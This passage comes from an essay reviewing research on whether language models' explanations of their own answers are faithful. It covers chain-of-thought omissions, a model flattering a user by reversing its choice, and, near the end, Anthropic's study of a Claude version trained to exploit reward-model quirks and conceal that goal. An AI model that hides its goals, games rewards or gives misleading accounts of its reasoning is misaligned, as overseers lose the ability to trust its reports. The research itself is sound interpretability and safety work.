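| From models also trained on correct reports for other characters | .74 | .75 |
| About new characters with no assigned weights, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| About the same new characters, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

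The original models served as outside observers here. They had information about what people generally want in a flat, but could infer almost nothing about Macbeth from it. The trained models must therefore have had some other source of information about the preferences they had learned.

The last two rows matter most for practical use, because most of the preferences people want to ask a model about were not assigned by anyone. These rows are also harder to interpret. A model with no assigned weights may prefer roughly what most people prefer, so it could describe its own choices fairly well by describing most people's. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale. The researchers tested the effects of the training only on choices between options with listed attributes.

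Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy with the renters' average of about 0.80. The comparison is loose because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person before averaging, whereas each figure for the models covers many characters at once.

Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices might have given a model a stored description of his tastes, which it could repeat without drawing on the process by which it chose. Daniel could likewise rely on his memory of living above a bar to report that he hates noise. Researchers could test for introspection by changing a model's internal activity, without retraining it, so that it weighs ceiling height differently, and then checking whether its report changes too.

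### Predicting a model's next answer

People often want an explanation so they can predict what a model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations help with such predictions. A model might read a description of a patient, say whether he had heart disease, and explain its answer. The researchers took a similar patient from the same data, differing in one or two details, and had five other models predict the first model's answer for this second patient. Each made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

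The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 30%. This reduction ranged from 11% to 37% among the 18 models, across 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics.

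A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but that knowledge needn't involve observing how they reached a particular answer. A model that treats age as very important in heart disease will tend to diagnose accordingly, and may also tend to mention age when asked about heart disease. Its explanation would then be a better guide to its answers than another model's.

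Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The explanations were useful on average, but a particular one could badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

### Finding what would change the answer

Another way to test a model is to have it show what its answer depends on. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, then to make the smallest edit that would reverse their judgement. They gave each model its edited review to see if its judgement changed. They also used a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

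A model can succeed without much self-knowledge, because changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would alter almost anyone's judgement of a review. The researchers would need to compare the model's edits with another model's to find out whether it has any advantage in explaining itself.

When researchers told models to identify the key evidence for their judgement before editing the text, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important, but they changed the models' judgements less often. The instruction therefore made the explanations more plausible but less accurate.

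In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to mention what had influenced their answers. In one example, a model must say why Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Suppose it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but changes its answer to "to take credit" when the researchers insert the word "secretly". Its explanation should then mention that word. If the insertion doesn't change the answer, the explanation should leave the word out.

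The researchers scored the models by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose insertions change 50 of 100 answers, and the model mentions the insertion in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that always mentions the insertion scores zero, and so does one that never mentions it.

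The models' scores started near zero. After the researchers rewarded the models for mentioning insertions only when these mattered, the scores rose to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on types of question the models had not trained on. The insertions were either phrases suggesting what the user believed or random words, and learning to mention one kind mostly didn't help with the other. Only one of the two models showed any transfer, and only from random words to the phrases about beliefs.

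Cheah and colleagues also trained models to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became about as good at this, but still struggled to mention the same influences when explaining themselves. An explanation can therefore leave out an influence that the model could identify if asked directly. Similarly, more of Nisbett and Wilson's students acknowledged the word pairs when asked about them directly.

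### Ratings that follow the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave models a task they could not complete. The models had to submit data, but a program rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the models rated their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state", but using it changed nothing about the task.

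The four models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points after using the tool. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. Szeider also told the models to ignore the wording and report only their progress on the task, but this did not remove the effect in two of the four.

Some of the drop might have happened anyway, because the description invited the models to use the tool when their strain was high, and unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones. But ratings also rose less over the whole session when this tool was available, which is harder to explain by that tendency.

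Szeider counts the result as a failure because the models' situation had not changed. But this was only known to be true of the task, since nobody measured the internal state that the ratings were supposed to describe. If an anxious person takes a sugar pill and says she feels calmer, she may be right. Szeider acknowledges that the wording might have changed the models' internal state and that the ratings might have reflected this accurately. Either way, someone supervising a model shouldn't take a lower rating as a sign that the work is going better.

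### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone has checked it. Among other things, the paper requires that the answer depend on the written steps and that the steps include every important influence on the answer. Because the steps come first, a reader may take them for a record of how the model reached its answer.

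Barez and colleagues collect cases where a model's explanation fails these requirements. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct length, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change. In one study, researchers put an answer into the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem, but they think even a modest rate of omission is dangerous.

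An older experiment resembles the one with the stockings. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. On later questions, the models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons without mentioning the position.

Barez and colleagues also looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 22% relied on them as accounts of how a model works. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers. They think chains of thought are still worth reading for communication and monitoring, and that a chain can be accurate without describing every internal calculation. If researchers change a written step and the answer changes with it, they have some evidence that the model was using that step.

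### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether models can explain themselves, partly because the researchers compared different things.

| Study | Models | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The method the model described and the steps they traced inside it |
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Reported weights and weights fitted to choices |
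| Mayne and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Predictions made with and without the model's explanation |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families | The model's judgement of a text before and after its own edit |
| Cheah and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | Whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it |
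| Szeider | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Ratings of strain before and after using a tool that did not affect the task |

Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode but gives their income as the reason. If people with low incomes tend to live in the postcodes it rejects, this explanation will help an observer predict its decisions, so it would do reasonably well in a test like that of Mayne and colleagues. But if researchers changed only the postcode and the decision changed, the explanation would not mention the cause.

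A model may also describe one aspect of its decisions accurately but not another. GPT-4o could report roughly how much ceiling height mattered to Macbeth's choices, but it may not have been able to describe the calculations behind them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its sum was wrong about the calculations it had used.

The models also range from small ones that anyone can download to some of the most capable available in 2025. A result about one may not hold for another, or for later models.

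Tests that alter the question have another problem. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may change its answer because someone removes a comma, or even when the question stays the same. So if the answer about Jordan changes after someone inserts "secretly", the meaning of the word may not be the cause. Researchers can check this by repeating the question unchanged and by making changes that shouldn't matter.

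Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, rather than as an account of how it reached its answer. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view of what reasons are for. A doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, and a good argument is useful however the model produced it. But to decide whether to rely on the model for her next patient, she needs to know what its answers depend on, and a good argument about this patient may not show that.

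### Cross-examining a model

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers argue that people already know how to decide whether to trust minds they can't see into, by asking for reasons, challenging them and noticing contradictions. They propose doing the same with AI systems, throughout their use and not only before release, and call this interactive explainability.

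Suppose Karen, the hotel manager, asks a model to choose between two applicants, Leo and Nina. It recommends Leo, citing his five years' experience with complaints to Nina's three. Karen starts a new conversation and gives the model the same files, but with the years of experience swapped. It still recommends Leo, now citing his Spanish. So Leo's extra experience can't have been essential to the first recommendation.

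Karen then goes back to the first conversation and asks how much languages matter for the job. The model replies that they hardly matter at all. When she points out that it has just recommended Leo for his Spanish, it apologises and recommends Nina. Karen can learn little from the apology, because models tend to agree with the people they are talking to.

Karen then puts Nina's file first, and the model recommends Nina. She repeats the test 20 times with each order, and the model recommends whichever applicant comes first in 33 of the 40 trials. The order of the files evidently affects its recommendations a great deal, though it never mentioned this. Karen would not have found this out if she had only asked for better reasons.

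This is easier with a model than with a person in one respect, because Karen can ask the model the changed question in a new conversation that contains nothing from the old one. A person who has already recommended Leo will remember doing so, and may adjust her next answer to be consistent.

Mayne and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 contradicted its own explanation when they changed a dilemma. In the first version, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

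Chater and Myers warn that a capable system could pass all such checks and still be unreliable or deliberately deceptive. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy in people either. Under further questioning, people in the card trick might have kept giving equally sensible reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Chater and Myers concede that we have grounds for trusting other people that don't apply to AI, such as a shared evolutionary history and similar experiences.

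### What inspection adds

Chater and Myers still see a need to study how models work internally, especially for safety and for finding faults. Anthropic's researchers had an unusually good opportunity to do this with a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, these programs supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these quirks, and the model tended not to reveal its goal when asked.

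The researchers found activity inside the model that represented the quirks, even in conversations unrelated to the quirks. When they suppressed this activity after the model had written a short poem, the chance that it would add a verse about the poem fell from about 48% to 12%. Someone questioning the model might have noticed the odd recipes and extra verses, but would have had to guess what connected them.

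The researchers knew about the hidden goal in advance, so they knew what to look for. A goal that nobody had planted would probably be much harder to find. Inspection is also slow. Karen could exchange the two files in less than a minute, but Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand what its tools showed, even for a question of only a few dozen words.
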